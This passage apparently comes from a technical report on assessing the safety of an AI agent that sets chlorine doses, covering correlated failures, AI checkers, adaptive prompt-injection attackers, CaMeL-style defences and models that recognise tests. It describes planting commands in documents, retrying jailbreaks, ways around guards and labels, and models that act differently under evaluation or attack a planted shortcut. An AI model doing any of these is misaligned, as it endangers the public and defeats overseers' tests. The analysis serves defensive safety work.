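Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical model of this effect in 1985. It covers all the programs that competent teams might write for a given job. The difficulty of a demand *x*, written *θ*(*x*), is the share of those programs that would fail on it. The model treats the programs of two teams that never communicate as independent draws from this collection, so both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)<sup>2</sup>. The chance that both fail on a random demand is the average of *θ*(*x*)<sup>2</sup> over all demands, which is larger than the product of the two failure rates unless every demand is equally difficult.

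As Littlewood and Rushby explain, if channel A fails on a demand, that demand was probably difficult, so channel B is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different demands difficult. With a separate difficulty for each method, *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub>, the result is

probability that both fail = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + covariance of *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub>.

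The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if demands that are hard for one method tend to be easier for the other.

The earlier example of two reactor systems with the same hard demands shows how large the covariance can be. Each system failed with probability 10<sup>-3</sup>, but they failed together with probability 10<sup>-4</sup> instead of 10<sup>-6</sup>. The covariance is therefore 9.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and accounts for 99 per cent of the joint failures. When one system fails, the other also fails one time in ten instead of one time in 1,000.

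If A's hard demands all came during storms and B's all came during frosts, the two would never fail together. The covariance would be −10<sup>-6</sup>, and the pair would be more reliable than independent components. Engineers who want diversity should therefore look for components with opposite weaknesses, which keeping the teams apart does not ensure.

The formula is exact, but an assessor needs to know the covariance to use it. Measuring the covariance directly requires observing joint failures, the rare events whose probability the assessor wants to calculate. The beta factor does not help, since its checklists describe duplicated hardware. Without further evidence, the assessor knows only that the pair fails no more often than the better of its two components. If each component fails on one demand in 1,000, the pair's probability of failure on a demand could be anywhere from zero to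 10<sup>-3</sup>. The argument from a possibly perfect guard is valuable because it does not require the covariance.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s many engineers hoped to make software extremely reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) tested whether such versions fail independently.

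Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked alone from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Using a different set of tests for each version kept the screening from removing the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

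The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The averages below also come from the published failure counts.

| Event | Observed, per million inputs | If failures were independent |
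|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 702 | 702 |
| Both versions in a pair fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two in a group of three fail | 37 | 1.1 |

The middle row is the closest to a guarded agent, which causes harm only if both components fail. Adding a second version reduced failures by a factor of about 54 on average, but the factor would have been about 1,900 if the versions had failed independently. Nearly all the joint failures came from the covariance between the versions' failures.

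The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and the shared ones turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, the faults that survive in two well-tested components are more likely to be shared.

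Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment, blaming its result on a casual development process, classroom programmers, a small problem and too little testing. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version study, only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

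In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than any in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that the six-version study counted identical faults, but a voting system can also fail when different faults make versions go wrong on the same input. Nobody had tested those six versions for independence. A NASA experiment did test 20 versions for it and also found dependent failures.

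The reply is convincing, partly because Knight and Leveson had concluded only that independence did not hold for this program. One careful counterexample is enough to stop engineers from assuming independence everywhere. Their critics had a point about scale, though, since the covariance among student programs from 1984 is not an estimate of the covariance between a language model and a chlorine guard.

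### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million inputs, and 27 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

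Most of the shared failures came from one geometric calculation. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Using another language or another company's agent often made no difference. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

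Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That drop is less impressive than it looks, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. The other 47 programs average about 173. Voting removes an error that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share. The groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures each.

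*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 12 models solving 224 programming problems. In simulated votes among five programs, the share of fully correct results rose from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That figure fell to 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference.

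Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what the problem allows. The overlap score rose from 2.0 on ordinary tests to 3.4 on edge cases. Part of that rise is an artefact, because the score can reach higher values when there are more tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. The share of program pairs with clearly dependent failures rose less, from 66 to 72 per cent. Still, any increase is a concern for anyone building a guard, because the inputs a guard must act on are mostly unusual ones.

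### What a second language model would catch

At the waterworks, the second model would judge doses instead of writing code, so evidence about the answers models give is more relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

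People can easily mistake the 60 per cent for the chance that a checker misses an error. If the checker works out its own answer and approves only a matching one, then

chance of missing an error = chance that the checker is also wrong × chance that it is wrong in the same way.

Kim and colleagues measured the last factor, which is how often the two models' answers match when both are wrong. If the checker also errs on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and 60 per cent of those errors match, it misses 30 per cent of the first model's errors. If the checker judges only whether a dose is safe, it can be wrong about a bad dose in just one way. The last factor is then 1, and the share of errors missed depends only on how often the checker errs on the doses that the first model got wrong.

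A checker may miss far more of the first model's actual errors than its ordinary test score indicates. Suppose the first model proposes 100 bad doses a year, and the checker misses one bad dose in 100 when engineers test it on bad doses chosen at random. At that rate, about one bad dose a year would get through. But the first model's bad doses are not a random sample. If ten of them follow readings that confuse both models, and the checker misses half of those ten, about six a year get through.

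Models from different companies share fewer mistakes than models from the same company. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even across companies. Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two groups measured different things, and most of the models they tested are now old, so it is unclear whether better models will make better checkers for one another.

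Recent evidence from law is discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from flawed questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, and traced some of the models' agreement to flaws in the test.

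Shared errors also distort measurement. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. If the waterworks used a model related to the agent to look for harmful doses within the permitted range, it would probably underestimate *u*, because that model would approve some of the agent's mistakes.

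### When correlation helps

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions. That suggests giving every checker a veto instead of a vote, so that a bad dose gets through only if all of them miss it. But a good dose would then need every checker's approval. With 15 checkers that each wrongly refused 5 per cent of good doses, the works would lose 54 per cent of its good doses if the refusals were independent, but only 5 per cent if all the checkers refused the same ones.

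Any one checker can veto a dose, so the checkers provide redundancy against bad doses, which cause harm only if every checker misses them. For good doses the checkers form a chain, because a good dose is given only if every checker approves it. If the checkers' errors are correlated, they are more likely to all miss the same bad dose, but fewer good doses are blocked because the wrongful vetoes overlap. The table shows this for two components that each fail 1 per cent of the time.

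| How the failures are related | Redundancy: both fail | Chain: at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 | 2% |
| They are independent | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| They always coincide | 1% | 1% |

The three-layer proposal by Bensalem and colleagues assigns the plan to a user layer, the surroundings to an operational layer and the machine's behaviour to a functional layer. Each layer relies on the guarantee of the one before, and a run counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold. Similarly, a chlorine dose is safe only if the order is proper, the limits suit the water that day, and the pump delivers what the agent ordered.

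Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas for the probability that all three layers succeed. Their example assumes success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and a 2 per cent chance that any given pair of layers fails together. In the last column below, all three layers fail on the same 1 per cent of runs, so the true probability of safety is 0.99.

| Method | Their example | Same 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
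| Subtract all three failure probabilities from 1 | 0.770 | 0.97 |
| Then add back all three pairwise overlaps | 0.830 | 1.00 |
| Then subtract the chance that all three fail together | 0.826 | 0.99 |
| Multiply each layer's success rate, given that the earlier layers succeeded | 0.857 | 0.99 |

The first formula gives a safe lower bound because it assumes the layers never fail on the same run. The third and fourth formulas are exact if their inputs are correct.

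The second formula is not a valid lower bound, although the paper presents it as one. It subtracts a run on which all three layers fail three times, once for each layer, and then adds it back three times, once for each pair, so the run is counted as safe. The formula therefore never gives less than the true probability of safety. In the last column it gives a probability of 1 when one run in 100 fails, and in the paper's own example it gives 0.830, above the exact 0.826. Adding back only two of the three pairwise overlaps would fix this, giving 0.81 in the paper's example and 0.99 in the last column, neither of which is too high.

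The two exact formulas should also agree, but in the example one gives 0.826 and the other 0.857, because the illustrative inputs are inconsistent with each other. With a 2 per cent overlap, the operational layer would succeed on about 91.6 per cent of the plans that pass the user layer, but Bensalem and colleagues assume 94 per cent.

They also warn that more overlap between the layers means a higher true risk. That would be right for redundant layers, but in a chain it is right only if the shared weakness also makes the individual layers fail more often. If each layer's failure rate stays fixed, more overlap means that fewer runs go wrong. They acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, writing that assuming independence makes the result too pessimistic when failures are positively correlated.

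For a chain, an assessor can in practice ignore correlation and add up the failure probabilities. The chance that at least one of three layers fails is never smaller than the largest of the three probabilities, so the sum is at most three times too high. For redundant components, however, multiplying the probabilities can give an answer that is a hundred times too low, as it did in the reactor example. In the waterworks formula *a*·*g* + *u* + *b*, the additions are therefore safe, and correlation is a problem only in the product *a*·*g*.

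### The case for diversity

Diverse components can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby think that people have read the experiments too negatively, since diversity can bring a large benefit even when the components don't fail independently. Nuclear plants have long used protection channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Airbus aircraft use diverse software in their flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure in the parts with that diversity over a vast number of flights. The evidence shows a benefit on average, but an assessor can't get a figure for a particular system from it.

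Comparing diverse components can also detect errors without determining which component is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The waterworks has no equivalent of a red signal, but it could hand control to a conventional dosing controller whenever two models recommended very different doses. This would not help if both models made the same mistake.

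A second language model is probably most useful in front of the guard, where it can stop a dose but can't approve one that the guard would refuse. The works can then measure the benefit without knowing the covariance, by counting the bad doses that still reach the guard. If the second model stopped nine in ten bad doses, the number reaching the guard would fall from 100 a year to ten, which is just few enough to meet the target under the most optimistic claim limit for shared causes.

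That count is uncertain. If ten bad doses occur in a year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 a year. The bad doses that get past two models may also be more unusual than other bad doses, so if a guard's claimed miss rate comes from testing, the guard needs to be tested again on doses of this kind. An assessor who relies on the lower count also gives the second model a safety role, and no current standard explains how to justify giving a language model that role.

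For permitted doses that do harm, the works cannot measure the benefit in the same way, because even the invented rate of 0.1 a year is too low to count. A second model may still help most here, since it can flag a dose that is within the limits but wrong for cloudy water, which a fixed rule would pass. The assessor can expect the average risk to fall but should keep the original figure for *u* in the calculation. A second model would also block more good doses. If it wrongly refused one in 1,000, it would add about 100 refusals a year, as many as the guard makes correctly.

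Engineers choosing a second model could replay a few hundred of the first model's bad doses and see which candidate catches the most. This is a better guide than a general test score or the company that made the model, because it tests the candidate on the kind of errors it would need to catch. Another copy of the first model with a different prompt would be the cheapest candidate, but the results for generated code suggest that it would make many of the same errors.

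## What happens to the numbers when an attacker adapts

Replaying a model's past mistakes is a sensible way to test a checker as long as new mistakes arise in the same way, but an attacker can change how they arise. The agent at the waterworks may read laboratory reports, delivery notices from the chlorine supplier and notes between operators, and an outsider may be able to add text to one of these. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, point out that the model therefore has no reliable way to treat a sentence in a document as information rather than as a command. Planting a command in such a document is known as prompt injection.

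An adaptive adversary also watches how the defences respond and chooses its next input accordingly. Most of the waterworks figures rest on the assumption that nobody is doing this.

### Rates without an operational profile

The model's error rate of one in 1,000 is an average over the situations the works normally meets. Suppose the model always errs in one situation, which accounts for one command in 1,000, and never errs otherwise. An attacker who can create that situation can cause a bad dose every time. Even a precisely measured average places no limit on the error rate in a situation the attacker chooses.

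The guard's average miss rate is just as fragile. The guard is deterministic, so its miss rate on any given input is either zero or one. An average of one miss in a million may make an input that the guard misses hard to find, but it gives no protection once an attacker has found one.

Attackers can also keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds. The agent issues a thousand commands in less than four days.

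| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 1% | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A request that failed once may succeed when the attacker repeats it, because the model's sampling is random. The guard is deterministic and will refuse the same overdose every time, so the attacker has to search for an input that the guard mishandles.

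The next table applies this to the main results so far.

| Earlier result | What it relies on | With an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The model's measured error rate, *a* | Situations come from the normal operational profile | Can be anything up to 1 |
| Statistical testing, including the rule of three | Tests resemble real use | Limits the risk only while nobody attacks |
| The sum *a*·*g* + *u* + *b* | Nothing about the profile | Still correct, but every term can rise |
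| ProbGuard's learned model of the agent | The agent behaves as it did in the recordings | The recorded frequencies no longer apply |
| The bound from the most cautious plausible theory | The true theory is on the list | Holds only if the list includes the attacker's behaviour |
| Multiplying the failure probabilities of several layers | The layers fail independently | The attacker can look for a situation in which all of them fail |
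| *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> | The next demand has nothing to do with B's faults | Rises to *p*<sub>B</sub> |
| A quasi-perfect guard | Demands that it mishandles are rare | Fails if the attacker finds one |
| A perfect guard | No input makes it fail | Still holds, under conditions |

### The product bound collapses

The proof of *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> treats "A fails" and "B is imperfect" as independent. An attacker can connect the two. If B has a flaw, the attacker looks for an input that triggers it and then steers A into making exactly that mistake. The probability that A fails, given that B has a flaw, is then close to 1, and the most that anyone can say is

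probability that the pair fails ≤ *p*<sub>B</sub> + shared causes.

In Littlewood and Rushby's example, where *p*<sub>B</sub> is 10<sup>-2</sup>, the bound rises by a factor of about 500, from 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to about 0.01. The allowance for shared causes probably has to rise too, since one stolen password may give an attacker access to both channels.

At the waterworks, how much an adaptive attacker worsens the numbers depends on which claim the operator wanted to make. The table assumes that the guard's probability of imperfection is one in 1,000, and it leaves out shared causes, harmful doses that the guard permits, and ways around the guard.

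| Claim | No attacker | An attacker who finds any fault there is |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful doses in the first year | 0.1 | 100 |
| Chance of any harmful dose | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected harmful doses if the agent halts after the first | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The top figure gets a thousand times worse because a faulty guard could now let through all 100,000 commands a year instead of 100. The other two don't change, because they never relied on the model's error rate. The theorem's pessimistic assumption that a faulty guard misses everything seemed excessive for ordinary operation, but it is about right for an attacker who has found the fault. (The bottom row also requires something to detect the first harmful dose, so an attacker who can falsify the analyser's readings defeats it.)

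Once an attacker adapts, passing random tests does little to lower the bound on the chance of harm. A guard with a one-in-ten chance of a fault could meet the target after 39,000 clean tests if nobody were attacking it, because any remaining fault would rarely matter. But an attacker could exploit a fault too rare for the tests to find, so the bound stays near one in ten. An operator that expects attacks should therefore spend more of its money on proof and less on random testing.

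### What a perfect guard still needs

A claim that a check is perfect still applies when an attacker adapts, because it covers every input, whoever chose it. But an attacker can send inputs that would never occur in ordinary operation, such as a command a million characters long. An assessor who had normal commands in mind when estimating the probability that the check is imperfect needs a new and probably higher estimate.

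For a very simple guard, engineers can avoid most of this problem by keeping the message format small enough to test every possible input. Suppose the guard accepts only four-byte messages and stores nothing between commands. There are about 4.3 billion such messages, so a computer that tests a million a second finishes in about 72 minutes. The result holds for every input, whatever the operational profile. The test does not cover the network software that delivers the messages, and it would not work for a guard that keeps a four-hour log, because there are far too many possible logs to test.

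Even a perfect guard protects the public only if the attacker can't change the rule, falsify the sensor readings or bypass the enforcement. An attacker who can edit the dose limit doesn't need to find a fault in the program. A false flow reading can make the guard approve an overdose, whether it comes from an attacker or a stuck meter. And if the pump accepts commands from elsewhere on the network, the attacker can send it commands without going through the guard.

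Two other weaknesses remain even if the attacker can't reach any of the three. First, the attacker may steer the model towards doses that are permitted but harmful, so *u* is no longer the invented one in a million. The engineers then have to judge the rule by the worst sequence of doses it allows, rather than by the doses the model usually picks when it isn't under attack. Second, the attacker may make the model propose only bad doses. A perfect guard refuses all of them, and the pump stays at its last setting. If one refusal in 10,000 leaves the water unsafe, 100,000 refusals a year produce ten harmful events instead of 0.01. The real figure would probably be worse, since nobody would be adjusting the dose when a storm came. The backup controller that takes over after a refusal therefore protects against attacks as well as errors.

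### The case against any probability

Some risk analysts think nobody should assign probabilities to intelligent attackers at all. In 2008, Louis Anthony Cox argued against a formula then common in American counter-terrorism, which multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. One of his objections was that an attacker's choices depend on what the defender does, so the defender cannot estimate the probability of an attack and then treat it as fixed when deciding what to do.

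Suppose the works believes that 90 per cent of attacks will come through documents and 10 per cent through the maintenance laptop, and spends its budget accordingly. An attacker who notices will choose the laptop, and the estimate becomes wrong because the works acted on it. Natural hazards such as storms do not adapt to defences like this. Data on the attackers who matter most is also scarce, because skilled attacks on safety equipment are rare and victims seldom publish details.

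Those are good reasons not to treat an attack rate as the same sort of number as a pump or valve failure rate, but they are weaker reasons for having no numbers at all. Automated attacks that scan the internet for known weaknesses happen often enough to be counted. An operator also has to decide how much to spend on security, and without any estimates must rely on intuition. An assessor can hold a degree of belief about a single attacker, just as about a single guard, although it may go out of date as soon as the attacker learns about the defences.

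### Probabilities for a stated attacker

A more modest approach is to make the probability conditional on the attacker's access and number of attempts. For example, "the chance of a successful attack is 1 per cent" becomes "an attacker who can only write in the documents the agent reads, and who gets 20 attempts, succeeds with a probability of at most 1 per cent". In 1993, Littlewood and several colleagues proposed something similar, which was to measure security by the effort an attacker spends before a breach, as engineers measure reliability by the time before a failure.

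AI companies now publish attack success rates for a given number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan with 1,810 prompt injections. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but the result for 15 attempts is hard to extrapolate to more. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6 per cent, and at least one of a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed. If attacks always succeeded in 8.5 per cent of the scenarios and never in the rest, a thousand attempts would do no better than 15. The figure for 15 attempts fits either possibility. The people who wrote the injections were also presumably not adapting to this model,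 because the injections came from competitions held in the first months of 2026 and OpenAI released the model in September.

Bayoumi and colleagues tested a two-layer defence against an attacker who could retry. The first layer adds protective instructions to every request. In the second, the same model checks its answer in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it classifies the answer as harmful. They tested 300 harmful requests on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model acted as the attacker, with up to ten attempts at each request. The last column below shows the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed if the attempts were independent and each had the fixed-test success rate.

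| Model and defence | Fixed test | Up to ten attempts | Ten independent attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no defence | 34.0% | 74.3% | 98% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 64% |
| Llama, no defence | 21.7% | 47.7% | 91% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 34% |

The layered defence helped in every comparison, but the fixed test greatly overstated the protection it gave. On Qwen, attacks in the fixed test succeeded on 11 of a sample of 100 requests. An attacker who was told only that each attempt had failed succeeded on 41, and one who saw the replies succeeded on 48, so most of the increase came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the replies.

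The measured figures are lower than the calculated ones, presumably because some requests are much harder than others. Treating attempts as independent therefore overstates the risk for the average request, although it may understate it for the easiest ones. Bayoumi and colleagues stress that ten attempts give only a lower bound on what a more determined attacker could do.

An earlier version of their defence added protection only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these produced 73 per cent of the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and protected every request. But with the final version, wrongful refusals of harmless requests worded to look suspicious rose from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama.

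The checker in the experiment was the language model itself, so these results apply to the proposal to put a second language model in front of the guard, but not to a deterministic range check. Even if the second model stops nine in ten of the first model's ordinary mistakes, the operator can't assume it will stop nine in ten attacks.

A practical advantage of the conditional approach is that engineers can enforce some of the conditions. The works could hand control to the conventional controller after the guard refuses 20 doses in a day, and keep it there until a person has investigated. The model produces about five bad doses on a stormy day, so ordinary errors would almost never reach that limit. An attacker searching for a fault in the guard would get 20 attempts instead of 100,000 a year. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that any of the 20 succeeds is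 about 2 per cent. The limit doesn't prevent harm from doses the guard permits, because it counts only refusals.

### Guarantees for every input

Other researchers accept only guarantees that hold whatever the attacker sends. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences that had looked strong on fixed tests and found that most failed against adaptive attackers. Cryptographers already use formal definitions of security that cover every attacker within stated limits on computing power, so they don't have to predict which attack will come.

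CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known attempt to apply this standard to language-model agents. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025, building on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains clearly how it works. Suppose an operator at the waterworks asks the agent to set the dose from this morning's laboratory report.

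1. A privileged model reads the operator's request, but never the report. It writes a short program that opens the report, extracts the recommended dose and sends it to the pump.
2. A quarantined model reads the report and returns the dose. It has no access to any tools.
3. A conventional program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed policies. One policy might be that a dose taken from an outside document needs a person's approval.

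If an attacker plants an instruction in the report to switch off the alarms, it has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. This is true however persuasive the instruction is and however many times the attacker tries.

Debenedetti and colleagues originally tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection. They reported that it completed 77 per cent of the tasks, a modest drop from the 84 per cent completed by an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

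According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the guarantee depends on the quarantined model having no control over which steps the agent takes. An attacker can still influence the values that model returns. A false report could give the dose as 3.9 instead of 2.0, and only a policy or the guard could stop that number from reaching the pump. Some tasks are also impossible because the right sequence of actions is written in an untrusted document. For example, an agent that has to follow a supplier's new maintenance procedure can't plan before reading it.

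The loss of performance is also much larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, since they normally need to see each page before choosing the next step. The adapted design plans every branch in advance, and it kept at most 57 per cent of leading models' performance. The attacker still can't add a step, but may be able to influence which of the planned branches the agent follows. The same weakness matters when several agents work together, which is the case *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines. The paper predicts that the performance loss will shrink as models get better at planning.

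*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the labels can be wrong. Suppose the plan sets the dose to 2.0, then raises it to 3.0 if the report says the water is cloudy. If the report falsely says the water is clear, the program skips the second step and the dose stays at 2.0. The dose depends on the report but is still labeled as trusted, because the program never ran the line that would have changed the label. The paper concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, gives a sound guarantee (one without such gaps) for the arbitrary programs that agents write.

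CaMeL checks its policies only at the moment of each tool call, so it can stop a bad step but can't ensure that a necessary one happens. *CaMeLoT* addresses this by checking a plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its rules can include liveness, meaning that something required eventually happens. This is useful at a waterworks, where never setting a dose is also dangerous.

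The insistence on universal guarantees seems right for the guard but unrealistic for the model. Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" as speculative, and when the waterworks agent is under attack, the only safe assumption is that it may propose anything. Even a universal guarantee leaves probability in the argument, because engineers can be wrong about whether it holds, as the gap in CaMeL's labels shows. The probability of imperfection measures that doubt. The most defensible claim for the waterworks attaches a probability to a universal guarantee, for example a 0.999 probability that no input will get an overdose past the guard, provided that the attacker can't reach the rule, the sensors or the pump.

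### Security levels and the Triton attack

Safety standards mostly leave deliberate attacks to security standards. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards. If an attack is reasonably foreseeable, the 2010 edition recommends a separate threat analysis and refers to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. IEC 61511, which covers process plants, requires a security risk assessment of the safety system.

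IEC 62443 has four security levels, which are easy to confuse with the four safety integrity levels.

| Security level | The attacker it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Someone who breaks the rules casually or by accident |
| SL 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial systems and moderate motivation |
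| SL 4 | The same, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

Each level describes a class of attacker, but the standard doesn't give a probability of success or a number of attempts. Engineers therefore can't multiply SL 3 by a failure rate or enter it in a layer of protection analysis. A plant could accurately report that a guard meets SIL 3 and SL 1, which would mean that the guard is very reliable but isn't rated to withstand a deliberate attack.

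The Triton attack of 2017 shows that safety controllers certified for high reliability can still be vulnerable to attack. Attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, were certified for use in functions up to SIL 3. Each had three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result. According to the security company FireEye, which investigated, the attackers gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used it to reprogram the controllers. Some of the controllers then detected a mismatch between their processors and shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the attack. FireEye thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

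The SIL 3 rating covers breakdowns and design faults, and the attackers needed neither, so the attack did not show that the rating was wrong. Once they could replace the program, the chance of failure on a demand of their choosing could have been 1. Three processors offer no redundancy against a new program loaded into all of them. The comparison between processors, which was designed to catch hardware faults, did reveal the attack, but a more careful attacker might not have triggered it.

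A mathematical proof of the original program wouldn't have helped either, because the controllers no longer ran that program. The physical key switch on the controllers would have helped if it had been set to block remote changes to the program, but during the attack it was set to allow them. The waterworks could put its dose limits behind a similar switch, so that someone had to turn a key at the cabinet to change them. That would protect the limits from anyone on the network, including the agent, as long as someone turned the key back afterwards.

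### A model that recognises tests

The model itself can also adapt, without any outside attacker. If it can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the test, the results don't represent its behavior in real use.

Models sometimes state openly that they suspect they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when a scenario was strange. Anthropic said it still considered the model safe, but took this as an urgent sign that the tests needed to be more realistic. For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the company withheld the full results of one set of tests. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the model often said it was being tested, and had probably recognised the other tests without saying so.

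The number of clean tests needed depends on what share of the tests the model recognises. Suppose it behaves perfectly in those and normally in the rest. If it recognises 13 per cent, the number needed to rule out a harm rate of one in a million rises only from 3.0 million to 3.4 million. If it recognises 99 per cent, the number rises to 300 million. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. Even 13 per cent could matter a great deal if the model mainly recognises tests of unusual situations, because that is where the works most needs to know what it will do.

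A model might recognise every test and still behave the same everywhere, so recognition alone does no harm. OpenAI uses the broader term metagaming for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task, and notes that it is a prerequisite for getting around safeguards but not harmful in itself. However, a clean test result can't distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that has learned to behave well only when it recognises a test.

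METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more worried if future models showed far less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. GPT-6 Astra followed in September with much better results. In one test, researchers placed a tempting shortcut in the system around some very hard hacking problems. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI acknowledges that this result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

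OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, continues the trend. According to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. An unchanged score is weaker evidence if the model recognises more of the tests. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always recognise them unless OpenAI changes course. More frequent signs don't establish that, but they make it hard for an assessor to claim that any particular test went unrecognised.

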